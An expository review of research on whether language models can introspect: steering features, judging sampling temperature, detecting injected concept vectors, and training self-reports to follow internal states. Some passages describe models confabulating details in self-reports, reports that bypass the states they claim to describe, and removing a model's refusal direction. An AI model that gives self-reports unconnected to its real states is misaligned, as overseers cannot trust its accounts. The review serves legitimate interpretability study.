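Information that can be decoded from a model's internal activity can also affect its answers. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active before the model answered, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model gave Sacramento. In another test, the model was given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous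 complication of pregnancy, were active, although the text didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a different illness.

If information is mental whenever it guides what someone does, the model had an idea of Texas, but the information that controls the narrowing of our pupils would also be mental. The stricter standard requires that the information be able to serve as one's own reason. It fits the preeclampsia case better, because the model justified its question by naming the condition. The rough sum near 92 seems to fail this standard, since the model cited carrying when it explained its answer. Decoding is not enough in either case, and a researcher who chooses the label "near 92" after looking at when a feature is active risks the psychologist's fallacy.

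Even the model's mention of preeclampsia might not report the earlier state. The symptoms were still in the text, so the model could have inferred the diagnosis again while writing its explanation. James would then count two representations of one illness, not a single idea. Nobody could test this on the woman's consonants, but here researchers could suppress the preeclampsia features only while the model generates its question, and see whether its later explanation changes. If the question were about appetite but the explanation still mentioned preeclampsia, the model would have inferred that diagnosis while writing the explanation.

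## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

Researchers have also asked whether a model can detect changes they make to its activations, which is a simpler question than where its explanations come from. They disagree about what detection would require, and part of the disagreement stems from a setting that many users can adjust.

### A temperature and a thermometer

When the software around a model picks the next token, a number called the sampling temperature affects how often it picks an unlikely one. If the model gives a token the probability p, the software picks it with the probability

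q = p^(1/T) / S,

where T is the temperature and S is the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens. Suppose a model makes "grey" 80 per cent likely and "purple" 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "purple" 20 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure falls to about 6 per cent, and at 2 it rises to about 33.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, used the temperature setting to illustrate a "lightweight" standard. By this standard, a model's report about itself is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. When they asked Google's Gemini for its temperature, it replied that it had no specific one. But a model that first wrote a sentence about elephants and then reflected on it could correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. The temperature had affected the sentence,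 which had then affected the judgement, so the case meets their standard.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

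Song and colleagues' definition depends on how much computation other ways of getting the same information require. If engineers found a way to read activations with less computation, a model that had counted as introspecting might no longer count, although nothing in it had changed. This is odd, but harmless for their purpose, because they wanted a definition that picks out the cases where asking the model has a practical advantage.

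They also repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. It nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. In a second study, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no more accurately than that used for other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either.

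The second study is limited evidence against privileged access in general, because temperature was an unpromising thing to test. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting affects the activations only through the words it helps to pick. A model could still have had some advantage in judging its own sentences, since it might detect that a word was one it would have given a low probability.

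### Having a state and registering it

Some researchers require more than privileged access. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as almost anyone would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The state caused this report, which is accurate and could not have been predicted from the conversation, but the model registered nothing about its own state until it said the word. Lindsey therefore also requires the model to represent the state itself, for instance as a thought about love, before or while reporting it. He accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such representations.

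Singh and colleagues call the same requirement second-order computation. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a set size. The rule could be very reliable, more so than someone reading the text could be, but it works like a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke without representing a fire. The difference resembles James's distinction between having a feeling and knowing about it.

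Passing is harder to define. Singh and colleagues admit that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, and they offer no decisive test. They would find a signal more convincing if the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer, and if it tracked the intervention itself rather than some cue that usually comes with it.

### Predicting one's own answers

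Before researchers began altering activations, they tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. As Singh and colleagues describe the result, a model predicted itself better than another model with the same information could. This seems to be privileged access, but a model could do it without representing any state as its own. If asked whether its answer to a riddle would be longer than ten words, for example, it could compute the answer without printing it and check the length. Binder and colleagues pointed out this possibility themselves.

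Siyuan Song and others then looked for the same advantage in models' knowledge of language and didn't find it. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, but have no further advantage in predicting themselves. This fits the finding that close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B could explain its features about as well as it could. Lindsey suggests calling such abilities self-modelling and keeping "introspection" for access to internal states.

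The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the privileged access hypothesis more cautiously, as the claim that a model can reach its own internal variables "under appropriate elicitation". The qualification is reasonable, since what models report depends heavily on the prompt. But it leaves the hypothesis open to Köhler's complaint about unnoticed sensations, because anyone can blame a negative result on the wrong prompt.

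### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment avoids the problem of the thermometer by putting a state into the model that the conversation doesn't reveal. To inject "bread", he first needs a pattern of activations that stands for bread. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread", records its activations just before it answers, and subtracts the average of its activations for many other words. This leaves a list of numbers, or vector, v. He then starts a new conversation and, at one layer of the model, replaces the activations h with

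h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already begun to talk about bread could infer the injection from its own words, as it might infer its sampling temperature.

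Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, and choosing the best setting after trying many slightly inflates the success rate. Even so, the difference between 20 and 3 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

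Lindsey considered several mundane explanations. The vectors did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which is evidence against a general bias towards yes. The detection rate was still 18 per cent when the prompt allowed the model to talk about any concept after saying no, which is evidence against the model claiming an injection just to mention the injected concept, such as bread. Random vectors worked much less well, and only at greater strengths, where the model claimed an injection on 9 of 100 trials.

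Other results count against a general ability to introspect. Lindsey also asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining injected thoughts. An injection raised the proportion of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. The concept sometimes affected answers in which the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, the model talked about the concept without reporting it as an injected thought, or produced nonsense.

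The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, though this may depend partly on how researchers measure strength. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by the strength. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) sets strength relative to the model's ordinary activations, so a strength of 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. If Claude's vectors grow similarly, the same multiplier adds a much longer vector at later layers.

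The successful answers also include details that nobody has checked. After Lindsey injected "constellations", the model described a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper. His method can confirm that the model was right about the injection and its subject, but not that anything was sudden, and he thinks the model may have made such details up. A correct answer is evidence that the model had access to a state, but it leaves open whether the model felt anything. It also isn't evidence that the model's report is complete, since a model that can name an injected word might still explain how it added two numbers without mentioning the rough sum near 92.

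Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not apply to newer models. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models he tested, but among the others, the more capable ones did not consistently do better.

### Why so many apples?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept, much as a person may come home sure that something in the room has moved but unable to say what. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers at its best layer, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9 per cent at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were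 only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would instead expect near misses, such as "ship" for "ocean".

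But the models did sometimes name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to say the word whether or not it has detected anything. They found that correct identifications fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. They also found that replacing the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word improved identification more than detection at every layer, so the two seem to depend at least partly on different processes.

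This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their own responses. It also shows that Lindsey's measure combines two abilities, detecting that a concept is present and identifying which one it is. A model that outputs "yes, apple" when the concept was "ocean" fails his test, although the "yes" may have depended on its internal state.

Qwen's "yes" may partly reflect an inclination to say yes during an injection. Lederman and Mahowald asked it other questions while injecting thoughts. At one of the settings where it otherwise seemed best at detecting injections, it said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injection of its own more often than either of these at this setting, so an inclination to say yes can't explain the whole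 effect. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

### Injection or obsession?

If a model can detect only that something is unusual, it might give the same report about an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a passage to the start of the prompt, without injecting anything into the activations. One such passage told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and must bring it into every answer. They tested five open models because they could not inject anything into Claude.

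When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", four of the five models often labelled the obsessive prompt "injected". Gemma-3-27B did so 48.5 per cent of the time, although it detected only 10.9 per cent of real injections. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost always answered "not injected". But "injected" may have been the more sensible of the two answers for a prompt that pushes the model towards sushi.

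Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

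The model could detect that a vector had changed something, but it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. When it reported any interference, it chose "injected thought" 52 per cent of the time after real injections and 38 per cent of the time after the obsessive passage. The model could therefore distinguish the two slightly, but the rates varied widely between concepts, and with another wording it performed near chance.

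Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. I think their result is good evidence for this in the models they tested, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their states. The obsessive passage was in plain view, so a model that didn't mention it failed at something that requires no introspection. Singh and colleagues also accept that a model could monitor what its states are about without knowing where they came from. Llama did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, much earlier than Claude. A change that early is rather like a change to the words the model reads, so it may be harder to tell from a strange prompt.

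### Pointing to the place

Asking a model where a change occurred avoids some of these problems, because a tendency to say yes doesn't help it answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered the activations at one of ten tokens and asked models which one. When the researchers instead replaced the token with the concept word and left the activations alone, the models seldom identified the right position, so they were not just pointing to the oddest word in the list. This is some evidence that the models were not simply detecting any kind of irregularity, though the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

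*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a small model can learn to say at which sentence researchers altered its activations, if they train it on examples of its own altered activations. It used questions about location, not yes-or-no questions, because small models tend to say yes to everything when their activations are altered.

*Did I See It or Think It?* extends the question to models that process images. The researchers show the model a plain grey square and inject a concept only while it answers. They score separately whether it reports an injection, whether it names the concept, and whether it claims to see the concept in the picture. A model that named a dog and claimed to see one would have used the injected information but mistaken its source. In a similar earlier experiment with text, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models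 he tested could both name the word and copy out the sentence correctly at rates well above chance.

### A default answer of no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma-3-27B detects injections. They found features in later layers, which they call gates, that make the model more likely to answer no. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different features in these earlier layers, but those features act on many of the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other processes in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

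A single direction that makes the model answer yes can't explain all its detections of injected concepts. If the detected concept vectors simply happened to point in that direction, reversing one should make the model answer no. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in reverse. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of the pairs. A circuit that responds to departures in many directions can explain this result, but it might still be an elaborate version of the rule that Singh and colleagues compared with real monitoring.

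The ability depended on how developers had trained the model. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could detect injections only after training on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other; training it to imitate good answers was not enough. Nobody trained these models to detect injections, so it isn't clear why learning to prefer one answer to another should help. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed for some other purpose.

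Developers also train assistants to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They conclude that refusal had been suppressing true detection. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where their models answered "no", the injection had often made "yes" ten to a thousand times more likely, relative to "no", in the middle layers.

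But the model may just have become more likely to answer yes, without getting better at detection. With the formula for sensitivity from the experiments on unnoticed shapes, d′ after the change is about 1.81. Before the change, d′ depends on the true false-alarm rate, which we can't determine from a count of zero. If that rate was 1 per cent, d′ was about 1.09 and the model's detection improved. If it was 0.1 per cent, d′ was about 1.85 and the model only became more likely to answer yes. Another change is harder to explain this way. Macar and colleagues trained one small addition to the model's activations, which raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

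### When the words give the answer away

In a study of beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model read a false statement, such as that George Auriol had worked in London, and then had to say where he had worked. The researchers measured how strongly the true and false answers appeared in the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. As in the test that had a model sort actions, the model may have worked out the group from the text.

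The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers whose only input was two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its layers process them. The classifiers were right 48 to 57 per cent of the time. So the task doesn't require privileged access, though a model might still have used it.

The problem also affects tests of whether models can control their states. When Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, they represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about them. He doubts that this requires awareness of their states, since the prompt names aquariums and the models may simply carry the word forward.

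*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue. The researchers had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn they gave it a score from 0 to 100 to maximise. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, for instance how positive they were, but the model was not told what the score measured. For comparison, the researchers reversed the score in some sessions and gave random numbers in others.

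In sessions on positive and negative sentences, the middle-layer activations became more positive over the 50 turns, even when the score rewarded the opposite or meant nothing. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some significant effects of the score, but these were small and inconsistent. This test is much stricter than the aquarium test. It also tests control, so a model could fail it and still be able to report the same state, as people can feel their hearts racing without being able to slow them.

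### Training a report to follow the state

A model may also be able to report information only if it appears in early enough layers. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose for invented characters and found that the preferences behind the choices moved five or six layers earlier as the models' reports became accurate. They then took a smaller model that had reported its preferences badly and trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. It reported its preferences much better than when they had trained every layer. They suggest that the part of the model that puts preferences into words can use only information that arrives early enough. If so, a preference could determine every choice and still arrive too late for the model to report it.

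A model trained on correct reports of its internal states may learn to produce the reports from something other than those states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this "causal bypass". The researchers found it after ordinary training on a task where they could check what the report depended on. They reduced it by changing the state during training, so that the model had to follow the change to give the right answer. Their results don't show whether models have privileged access without such training. To test for that, they propose training a separate model to predict the first model's answers and seeing whether it does as well as the first.
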